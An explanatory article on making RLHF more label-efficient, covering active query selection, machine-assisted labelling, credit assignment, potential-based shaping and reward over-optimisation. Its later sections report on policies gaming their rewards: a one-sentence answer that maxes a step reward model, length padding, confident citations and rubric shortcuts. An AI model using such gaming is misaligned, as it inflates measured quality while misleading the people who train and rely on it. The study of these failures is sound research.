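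The larger reservation is that the rater was simulated by another reward model, which the team built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator drew each choice at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. It also computed the win rates, so a policy could have raised its win rate by learning the simulator's mistakes. The team argues that a model much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy makes choices complex enough to stand in for people's. That reasonably addresses the concern that the simulator was too simple, but not the concern that it was too regular. The system's own reward model assumes the Bradley–Terry rule, and the simulator followed it exactly, with one underlying reward and none of the errors people make when their attention lapses.

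The gain might be smaller with real raters, because the pairs an ensemble disagrees on may often be ones that people also find hard, such as two fluent answers that differ in one technical step. If raters skim those pairs, their labels carry very little information. The selection rule will still keep choosing such pairs if it assumes that raters are attentive.

There is little direct evidence on this, and none of it is encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested methods on simulated robots and mazes. When crowd workers' real preferences replaced computed labels, no method did better by choosing its questions than by asking at random. But none of the methods fitted the crowd's labels well, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

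### Fresh responses or chosen questions?

The tenfold gain comes from two changes combined. The policy keeps writing fresh responses, and the ensemble picks among them. Fresh responses should help even without that selection, and Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) give the theoretical reason in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Pairs from the starting model mostly compare answers that a well-trained policy would rarely write. Each batch of labels moves the policy closer to the ideal, so its next answers are more relevant and the next batch of labels is more informative.

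In their model, the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to ln(1/ε) if every batch of responses comes from the current policy, and to 1/ε² if all the labeled responses come from the starting model. For an error of 0.1, these are 2.3 and 100, before constants. The proof requires large enough batches, labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and a policy of a simple linear form.

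Evidence that it helps to choose which responses to compare is mixed. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. They selected the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this did no better than random pairs under one strong judge and worse under another, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suspect that a modern pretrained model's random responses are already varied enough to learn from.

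Selection did help in one case, a harmlessness task with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Training on random pairs sometimes cut the model's average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 to 12 points, while training on selected pairs left it almost unchanged. This doesn't test the DeepMind method, because picking the largest gap in implicit reward favours pairs on which the policy already has a firm preference, whereas an ensemble looks for pairs on which the reward model has no firm preference.

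In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) test ensemble disagreement more fairly, using it to decide which prompts to send to the rater. The policy writes 20 responses to a prompt, and each reward model in the ensemble votes for the best. If the votes are scattered, the prompt goes to the rater. If they agree, the ensemble labels the pair of responses it is most confident about. The ensemble's labels are used to train the policy but not the reward models, because training the ensemble on its own labels would only make it more confident in its existing predictions.

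On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, routing by disagreement took 31,500 labels, compared with 45,300 for the best earlier method of the same kind and 64,000 for random pairs on every prompt. It also scored higher than both on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it matched the earlier method with a third fewer labels, in a single run. Singhal and colleagues also compared it, on a 1-billion-parameter model, with sending the same share of prompts to the rater at random. Routing by disagreement did better at every label budget, averaged over three runs. The reduction in labels is much smaller than tenfold. The rater was also a reward model that always picked the response it scored higher, which makes it even more regular than DeepMind's simulator.

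It isn't settled whether the most uncertain pairs are the best ones to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 open models and compared several ways of pairing them for a language-model judge to label. Two rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality did better than a rule based only on uncertainty, and matched or beat existing methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The labels for such pairs are easy to predict, so they carry few bits of information. But training also uses the text of the two responses, and a model may learn more from a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one than from a subtle one.

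### Which differences are worth exploring

Exploring responses whose value is uncertain can still lead to useless comparisons. Several exploration methods use optimism, treating a response of uncertain value as if it were good so that the policy tries it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with an example of three possible answers. A has a true reward of 1, B and C have 0, and the algorithm measures its uncertainty relative to A. It doesn't know how B and C compare with A, so it keeps sampling B and C. The rater then compares B with C, which reveals nothing about A.

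Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the best one for up to exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If r_max is 20 times β, that is about 240 million comparisons. Always comparing new answers with ones from the reference model doesn't solve the problem, since a poor reference model loses almost every time and the label is predictable. Li and Yan propose pairing an answer from the current policy with one from the policy just before it, and the number of comparisons their algorithm needs no longer grows exponentially. Their proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and a Bradley–Terry rater.

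Another approach keeps a record of what past comparisons have tested. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) describes each pair by the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two responses. It then adds a bonus to the DPO objective that is large for differences that were small in past pairs. If a hundred earlier pairs differed only in length, another such pair gets roughly a tenth of the bonus of a pair that differs in some new respect. The method beat earlier exploration methods in the paper's experiments. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, which is a strong assumption about what people value.

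### Letting a machine write some of the labels

Developers can also get more training data from each human label without changing the questions they ask. In *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025), the reward model is a language model that reasons in writing about which of two responses is better and then gives a verdict. It writes several judgements for each pair that a person has labelled. Judgements that match the person's label count as good and the rest as bad, and each good judgement forms a training pair with each bad one. Two good judgements and three bad ones therefore make six training pairs from one label.

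The method also gives more weight to pairs of judgements the model was confident in, measured by the probability the model assigned to its own reasoning. Pairs in which both the right and the wrong judgement were confident get the most weight. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on 3,000 labelled pairs reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same pairs and 80.1% for GPT-4o.

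The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary reward model scored below 50%, worse than chance, on two other tests. It is also puzzling that accuracy fell from 83.9% to between 66% and 68%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.5% in that test, when Zhao and colleagues removed either the sampled judgements or the weighting. All six pairs still rest on one human verdict. If that verdict is wrong, a confident and correct judgement lands in the worst category and gets the heaviest weight, so the procedure amplifies errors in the labels as well as useful information.

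The opposite division of labour gives the easy cases to a machine and the hard ones to people. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has GPT-4o label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Labels near the top are mostly right. Near the bottom, the reward model contradicts the label it was trained on, usually because GPT-4o got a hard case wrong. RLTHF automatically flips the labels at the very bottom, sends the pairs just above them to people, and drops a doubtful stretch in the middle. It includes the human labels several times in the training data so that the far more numerous machine labels don't outweigh them. Then it trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

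On Anthropic's public preference data, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. Reward models usually score much lower on raw human judgements (72.4% for InstructGPT's), which suggests the labels in this test were unusually consistent. With a Claude model as judge, policies trained on the result beat the fine-tuned starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the same number of human labels on random pairs and 55.7% for human labels on every pair. Xu and colleagues think their version beat full human labelling because it discards noisy pairs.

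Without any human labels, five rounds of the procedure raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when people were involved. The reward model could sort GPT-4o's labels, but those labels were its only source of information about what people wanted.

The method therefore needs a machine labeller that is roughly accurate and whose mistakes follow no pattern. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer summary, for example, the reward model learns that preference and ranks those pairs near the top, where people check fewer than one pair in a thousand.

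## One label for a whole response

A reward model can score every response, but each score still covers the whole response, so the credit assignment problem remains unsolved.

Suppose an assistant answers a tax question in five sentences, the fourth is false, and the user gives a thumbs-down. Training on that rating then makes the four true sentences less probable along with the false one.

Suppose the assistant answers this question many times, and each sentence is true 90% of the time, independently of the others. The user gives a thumbs-up (1) if all five sentences are true and a thumbs-down (0) otherwise. The user approves 0.9⁵ = 59% of answers, so the baseline is 0.59, and a thumbs-down gives every sentence in the answer a credit of −0.59.

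Over many answers, true sentences become more probable and false ones less so. A false sentence gets −0.59 every time it appears. A true sentence gets +0.41 if the other four are also true, which happens 66% of the time, and −0.59 if they aren't, so its average credit is +0.07.

This is slow because a true sentence's average credit is only 0.07, while each single credit is either +0.41 or −0.59. It takes about 210 rated answers for that average to stand two standard errors above zero. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating, that means 21,000 answers. With longer answers of fifty sentences, each true 99% of the time, the user still approves about 60% of answers, but a true sentence's average credit falls to 0.006 and the number of ratings needed rises to about 25,000. A real policy generalizes across prompts, so it needs fewer ratings per sentence, but longer answers still slow its learning.

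### Predicting the score partway through

Baselines remove some of the noise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and most open reasoning models now use, scores several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Sentences then no longer get credit just because the question was easy. But each response still has only one adjusted score, so its fourth sentence gets the same credit as its first.

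A value function can. It gives the expected final score for a response that has been written only up to some point. In the tax example it starts at 0.59, rises to 0.66, 0.73 and 0.81 as each true sentence arrives, and drops to 0 at the false one. There are two common ways to turn these values into credit:

| How the credit is computed | 1 (true) | 2 (true) | 3 (true) | 4 (false) | 5 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
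| Score minus one baseline | −0.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Score minus the value before the sentence | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.73 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Value after the sentence minus value before it | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.08 | −0.81 | 0 |

The value before each sentence can serve as a baseline that changes along the response. Like any baseline, it leaves the average update unchanged even if the value estimates are wrong. Subtracting it avoids penalizing the sentence after the error but still penalizes the three before it.

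A single answer is enough to locate the false sentence from the change in value, but only if the values are accurate. If the value function overrates confident sentences, every confident sentence gets undeserved credit, and averaging over more answers does not remove this error.

*VinePPO*, a 2024 paper, found that the value networks in standard training estimate poorly on reasoning tasks, as Lafuente-Mercado (2026) notes in *ARCA*. VinePPO instead estimates the value at each step of a response by having the policy finish the response several times from there and averaging the scores. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried this with three completions per step. Each training iteration took about five times as long, but the method needed fewer iterations on a task the model could sometimes solve.

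When there is an answer key, checking those completions against it provides new evidence. With human feedback, nobody will rate the completions, so a reward model has to score them, and its errors carry over into the values. Some reward models can score unfinished text directly, without any completions. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) traces how one such model scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy as they grew. The score fell when an answer opened with "It is" and jumped when "Rome" appeared. It fell again when "GA" was added, which turns the answer into a town in the US state of Georgia.

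### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

The idea of rewarding progress is much older than language models. Reward shaping adds extra rewards along the way to guide a learner whose real reward comes late, but it can go badly wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a simulated bicycle rider that learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward for progress again and again.

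Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each situation. The extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards, which is normally 1 within a single response. The theorem is that adding F never changes which policy is best. Other kinds of extra reward may change it. A rider who circles back to the starting point gains nothing, because the potential there is what it was before.

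With γ = 1, the potentials of all intermediate points in a written response cancel, and the extra rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is 0 for every finished response, the total is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. The extra rewards therefore don't change the ranking of responses, however bad Φ is.

The same cancellation limits what safe shaping can do. The credit for a sentence is the final score plus all the extra rewards from that sentence onwards, which equals the final score minus Φ before the sentence. This is the second rule in the table, with Φ as the value function, so this kind of shaping is a baseline. It reduces noise but adds no new judgment of any sentence. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves a similar result for learners that store value estimates. A learner that receives the shaping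 reward makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ as its initial estimate, which the data then corrects.

The theorem still holds when Φ is learned, but developers usually apply learned step scores in ways that violate its conditions. If they add up the raw scores instead of the differences, a policy can gain by writing more steps, much as the bicycle rider gained by circling. If they count the last step's score towards the total, Φ(end) is no longer zero, and the policy can gain by writing endings that the scoring model rates highly. If they give each step only its own change in value, the errors in Φ no longer cancel.

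### Labels on parts of a response

Marking the false sentence adds information. In the tax example, a thumbs up or down carries at most 0.98 bit, while a true-or-false mark on each of the five sentences carries up to 2.3 bits. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) made an early case for labelling in more detail, arguing that one score gives little guidance on long text and that annotators struggle to say which of two answers is better overall when both contain a mixture of faults. Asking them what kind of error each passage contains avoids that judgement.

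Marking passages is slow, and the marks can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and put the share of wrong labels at about 20% in PRM800K, a public dataset of human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions.

For code, unit tests can label parts of a response automatically. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a strong coding model rewrite reference solutions as several small functions and generate unit tests for each function. The policy then wrote the function bodies. To label one of the policy's functions, the team inserted it into the reference program and ran that function's tests, so bugs in the policy's other functions couldn't affect the label.

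The team trained one copy of each policy on pass-or-fail labels for whole programs, using a loss for binary labels, and another with function labels added. On easy benchmarks the two scored about the same. On the two hardest, function labels helped a little:

| Policy | BigCodeBench Hard, whole-program labels | With function labels | LiveCodeBench, whole-program labels | With function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
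| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 11.5% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 12.2% | 12.8% | 12.7% | 13.1% |

The paper reports the middle row as gains of 11.3% and 9.5%, but BigCodeBench Hard has only 148 problems, so a rise from 11.5% to 12.8% means solving 19 problems instead of 17. Scores improved on both benchmarks across three training runs, which makes luck alone a less likely explanation, but the effect is small.

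The labels themselves are good. In programs that failed, Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions labelled as wrong with the reference versions, which repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled as right repaired 1.2%.

### Scoring every step with a model

Most text can't be run like code, so developers often train a model, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tried this early in the project and gave it up. Their reasons, summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), were that nobody could say what counts as a step in general reasoning, that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs constant retraining.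 They also dropped a plan to search over partial solutions because the value model meant to guide the search was hard to train. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first stage of reinforcement learning used only tasks that fixed rules could check.

Later experiments mostly support this worry, though "inevitably" is a strong word for one company's early experience. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, using a step reward model as the only source of reward. When that model was Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%.

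Tiwari and colleagues then asked how much of the gain came from style. On AIME problems from a different year, the untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641. When they had the trained policy's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, which erased 43% of the gain. The other 57% survived the rewording, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

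When trained with a step reward model from the Qwen family, the policy learned to answer every problem with only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. This reward model detects the first wrong step, and a sentence without any mathematics has no wrong step to detect. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

Tests on fixed text gave mixed results for these reward models. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores of this Qwen model and a larger Skywork model by less than 0.1 in most cases. But the Qwen model mostly failed to detect when a solution was paired with the wrong question, and it still gave high scores to many solutions with an invented assumption added. It resisted a deliberate search for strings that inflate its score, but ordinary training still produced responses that exploited it.

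The setting was harsh, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems and so could earn little reward from correct solutions. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used easier training problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 31.2% on the school-level problems of GSM8K when a step reward model was its only reward, and 71.1% when it was trained on final answers. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 92.0% and 92.3%. The damage from a step reward model can therefore be severe or almost nothing, depending on the policy, and is hard to predict.

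### Dividing one score among the tokens

Another approach needs no extra labels and no step reward model. It divides the single score unequally, giving each token t a weight w_t, with the weights adding up to 1:

update = (R − b) · Σ_t w_t · ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)).

Uniform credit gives every token the same weight. The alternatives derive the weights from the policy's own calculations. Surprisal weighting favours tokens to which the policy assigned low probability. Entropy weighting favours tokens after which the next choice becomes more certain. Divergence weighting favours tokens whose probability has moved furthest from the reference model's.

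Lafuente-Mercado argues that these weights work poorly under LoRA, a popular method that saves memory by freezing the model and training only a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter barely changes the output probabilities, so surprisal and entropy mostly reflect the frozen model, and rescaling the tiny differences in divergence can exaggerate them. The proposed alternative, ARCA, runs the text through the model with the adapter on and then off, and weights each token by the distance between the model's final internal representations in the two runs.

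On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, ARCA spread credit more sensibly than the three older schemes, using the equivalent of 33% of the tokens where they used 5 to 7%. That didn't produce better answers. On 200 held-out mathematics problems, uniform credit got 62.0% right, entropy weighting 60.0%, ARCA 59.0%, divergence weighting 56.5% and surprisal weighting 52.0%. When a problem counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, entropy weighting came first with 70.0%, then ARCA with 68.0% and uniform credit with 67.5%. ARCA's three-point deficit to uniform credit on the first measure is six problems, which could easily be noise with one training run each.

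The weights also may not help much, because they measure where the policy is uncertain or where training has changed it, not where the answer is right or wrong. If the adapter affects a true sentence and a false one equally, ARCA gives them equal credit.

### When every response fails

Credit assignment needs some variation in the scores. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, each one minus the group's average is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. For pass-or-fail rewards the chance of this is

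p^G + (1 − p)^G,

where p is the chance that one response passes and G is the number of responses in the group. With a 5% chance of success and eight responses, it happens 66% of the time. Only the KL penalty still acts, pulling the policy back towards the reference model.

Models often fail every attempt at a hard problem. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model did so for 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and for 82.9% in a harder set. After one pass of training, these shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. When both responses in a preference pair fail, one is still marked as better, so preference pairs avoid the problem only in a narrow sense.

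Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether denser rewards help when a model never succeeds. Their task was to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved at the start. One method estimated values by completing the response from each step, but every completion failed. The value was therefore zero before and after each step, so no step received credit. A method that rewards variety among attempts also failed.

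They also took the values from two stronger helper models, which solved about 65% and 85% of these problems. About 50% of the steps now earned some credit with the weaker helper and about 60% with the stronger one, but in both cases the policy's responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the policy for their values to be useful.

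The policy learned the hard task from pass-or-fail labels alone when training included an equal share of easier problems, which were networks with five branches of five nodes. Other easy problems didn't help. With only two branches, the policy learned to try two and stop. With paths of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. Mixing all the difficulties together also worked, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right one. These results come from one small model and one artificial task, but the explanation is general. The easier problems produced some successes, so the policy could learn from the labels.

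VeriGate, the method in Agrawal and colleagues, uses the final answer to set the reward whenever at least one response in the group is right, and uses the step reward model only when all of them are wrong. Each token then gets the total score of its own step and all later ones, relative to the rest of the group. With VeriGate, the small policy scored 72.1% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% using final answers alone, and no longer collapsed to 31.2%. On AMC, a set of harder competition problems, its score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

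The paper's average gains of 20% and 12% are relative, and they depend on a few small tests. The 7-billion-parameter policy's gain on AIME, from 6.67% to 10%, is one extra problem out of 30. The step scores were supposed to help most on prompts where every response had failed, but on a selected set of these, the rate of correct answers stayed close to zero under all the methods, including this one. The policy could also exploit the scores by padding a response with extra steps, which raises the response's total if the step scores are positive. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the scores in a group gives the policy no advantage, but the proof doesn't cover this kind of padding.

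### New information or a guess

A denser reward adds information when the verdict on a part comes from examining that part, for example with a reader, a unit test or a completion checked against an answer key. In the coding experiment, about 1,400 of the 3-billion-parameter policy's training programs passed their overall tests but contained a function that failed its own. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored labels that conflicted with the program's overall result, the policy's score fell back to 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard, exactly the whole-program score, and to 11.9% on LiveCodeBench. The policy still got labels showing which function had broken a failing program, so most of the benefit seems to have come from bugs that the overall tests had missed. The differences are only two or three problems, so the result only suggests that finding new errors helps more than locating known ones.

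Without such a check, the verdict on each part is a guess. Guesses can be good, because a pretrained language model may well know the correct tax figure, but they can also be biased toward one verdict. Nechnech and colleagues replaced the unit tests with the judgement of a language model, GPT-5.4 mini. It agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the functions that failed them but on only 52.2% of those that passed, so it rejected nearly half of the working code. Training on its labels gave worse results than training on the tests.

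Some faults in a response aren't in any particular sentence. A five-sentence tax answer can leave out the one deadline that matters even though every sentence is true, or its tone can be wrong throughout. Labels on the individual sentences would all be positive, and only a judgement of the whole answer would catch the problem.

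## What goes wrong when a weak reward is optimised hard

Reward models, step scorers and users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings all estimate what people want, and training increases this estimate, the proxy reward. At first, people usually judge the policy to be improving too. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises but people judge the policy to be getting worse. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

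Noise alone does not normally cause this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what noise does by itself. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus a random error, both follow a bell curve, and both average zero. Among responses with a proxy reward of x, the average true reward is then

x · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)),

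where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the error varies as much as the true reward does, a response that scores 2 points is really worth 1 point on average. The developer gets half the promised gain, but pushing the proxy higher still gives a better policy. For the true reward to fall, there must be errors of another kind, such as a reward model that consistently overrates certain responses.

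Poor coverage is a different problem from over-optimisation. If the labelled prompts include no medical questions, the policy may answer medical questions badly throughout training, and the remedy is to label more varied prompts. Over-optimisation also happens on the kinds of prompt that raters covered, because training changes the responses. Stopping training earlier prevents over-optimisation but does not fix poor coverage.

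### How training finds the errors

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of tax answers and always prefer the more accurate one, which in most pairs is also longer and more formal. Rules that reward accuracy, length or formality all fit most of the labels, and a one-bit label doesn't show which rule the rater used. The reward model learns some mixture of them, and length is much easier for a network to detect than an error in tax law. The mixture can also include odd rules, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

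Such a mistake can be almost invisible before the policy is trained. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The starting model writes A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. People would accept A 90% of the time, B 60% and C 40%. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptance rate, plus 0.4 for a confident-sounding citation, which only C contains. The rewards are therefore 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C.

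If a developer tests this reward on random pairs of different responses from the starting model, it picks the better response 92% of the time, because nearly all those pairs compare A with B. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Lowering β, the price of moving away from the reference model, therefore means optimising harder:

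| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 47% |

Mild optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B is gone, further optimisation can raise the reward only by replacing A with C. The reward model's one serious error then affects 86% of responses, up from 2%, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

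### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this curve with human raters would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

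They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy, in nats (the unit when the logarithm has base e). For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses costs about 6 nats. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

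best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. This β measures how fast the gains decay and is not the weight of the KL penalty.

The formulas give the distance d at which the gold reward peaks and optimisation should stop. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gold reward falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold reward falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Once the gold reward drops below its starting level, the policy is worse than it was before optimisation. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000.

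Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, more comparisons raised the peak gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. Four passes through the same data gave the same gold reward as one, but one pass through four times as much data gave a much higher gold reward. The limit was therefore the information in the labels, not the amount of training.

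Gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the bigger policy didn't over-optimise more. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve gold reward at a given distance. It only made the policy stop sooner, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between what people choose and what they really want, which a gold model built from human choices can't show. The measured curves therefore leave out any harm from raters' own mistakes.

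### Longer answers as a shortcut

Length is the best-documented shortcut. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference pairs, and the answers grew longer in every case. To see how much of the higher reward came from length alone, they grouped the answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards before and after training within each range.

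| Dataset | Where the preferences came from | Average length in tokens, before and after | Share of the reward gain left among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, questions answered from the web | Human raters | 100, then 230 | 2% |
| Stack, technical questions | Upvotes on a website | 203, then 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, conversations | Generated automatically | 59, then 94 | 27% |

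Almost all of the gain on WebGPT came from longer answers. The starting answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less room to gain by lengthening them.

The team then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, preferred this policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated raters' preference for length can't fully explain these results, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-trained policy on both datasets but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Without the KL penalty, the length reward did little better than that. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive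 padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding content.

A reward model trained on 19,600 labelled examples from WebGPT learned mostly to favour longer answers. It predicted 61.5% of human choices, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. Balancing the training pairs so that neither long nor short answers won more often removed the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

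*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correcting for length removes one shortcut but otherwise leaves the reward model unchanged. Designers can only correct for shortcuts they have thought of. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) still lists longer answers and heavier formatting among the things that reward models overrate.

### What later measurements added

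Later work found the same curve with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, which have no reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold reward. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not stop win rates from declining, and may have made the decline worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation can begin before training completes one pass through the data.

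Hard optimisation can also go wrong when the reward is much more detailed than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt, and had GPT-4o mini mark which criteria each response met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. On difficult medical prompts, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On research questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% within 600 steps.

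Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would shift a whole curve up or down, not bend it. They concede that the stronger judge's own errors might change as the policy does. To reduce the problem, they hid a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was rewarded every time. On the research questions, this raised the policy's average late-training score from 50.4% to about 57%, but the policy still found shortcuts, and its score fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak.

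*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning experiment in which accuracy improved little before it fell. Between training steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. By the end of training, accuracy on a pool of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before training. The answers had grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

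Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the responses as independent draws from a bell curve of true rewards with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

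where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of the compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. The first is that a policy that moves only K nats from its starting point can't gain more than σ√(2K), no matter how much information the labels provide. This matches the early part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. The second comes from the number of labels. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and, in this model, give no information about any others. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, which grows very slowly with m. Since K and ln(pM) should grow together, and best-of-n moves the policy about ln n nats, doubling the number of comparisons justifies roughly doubling n.

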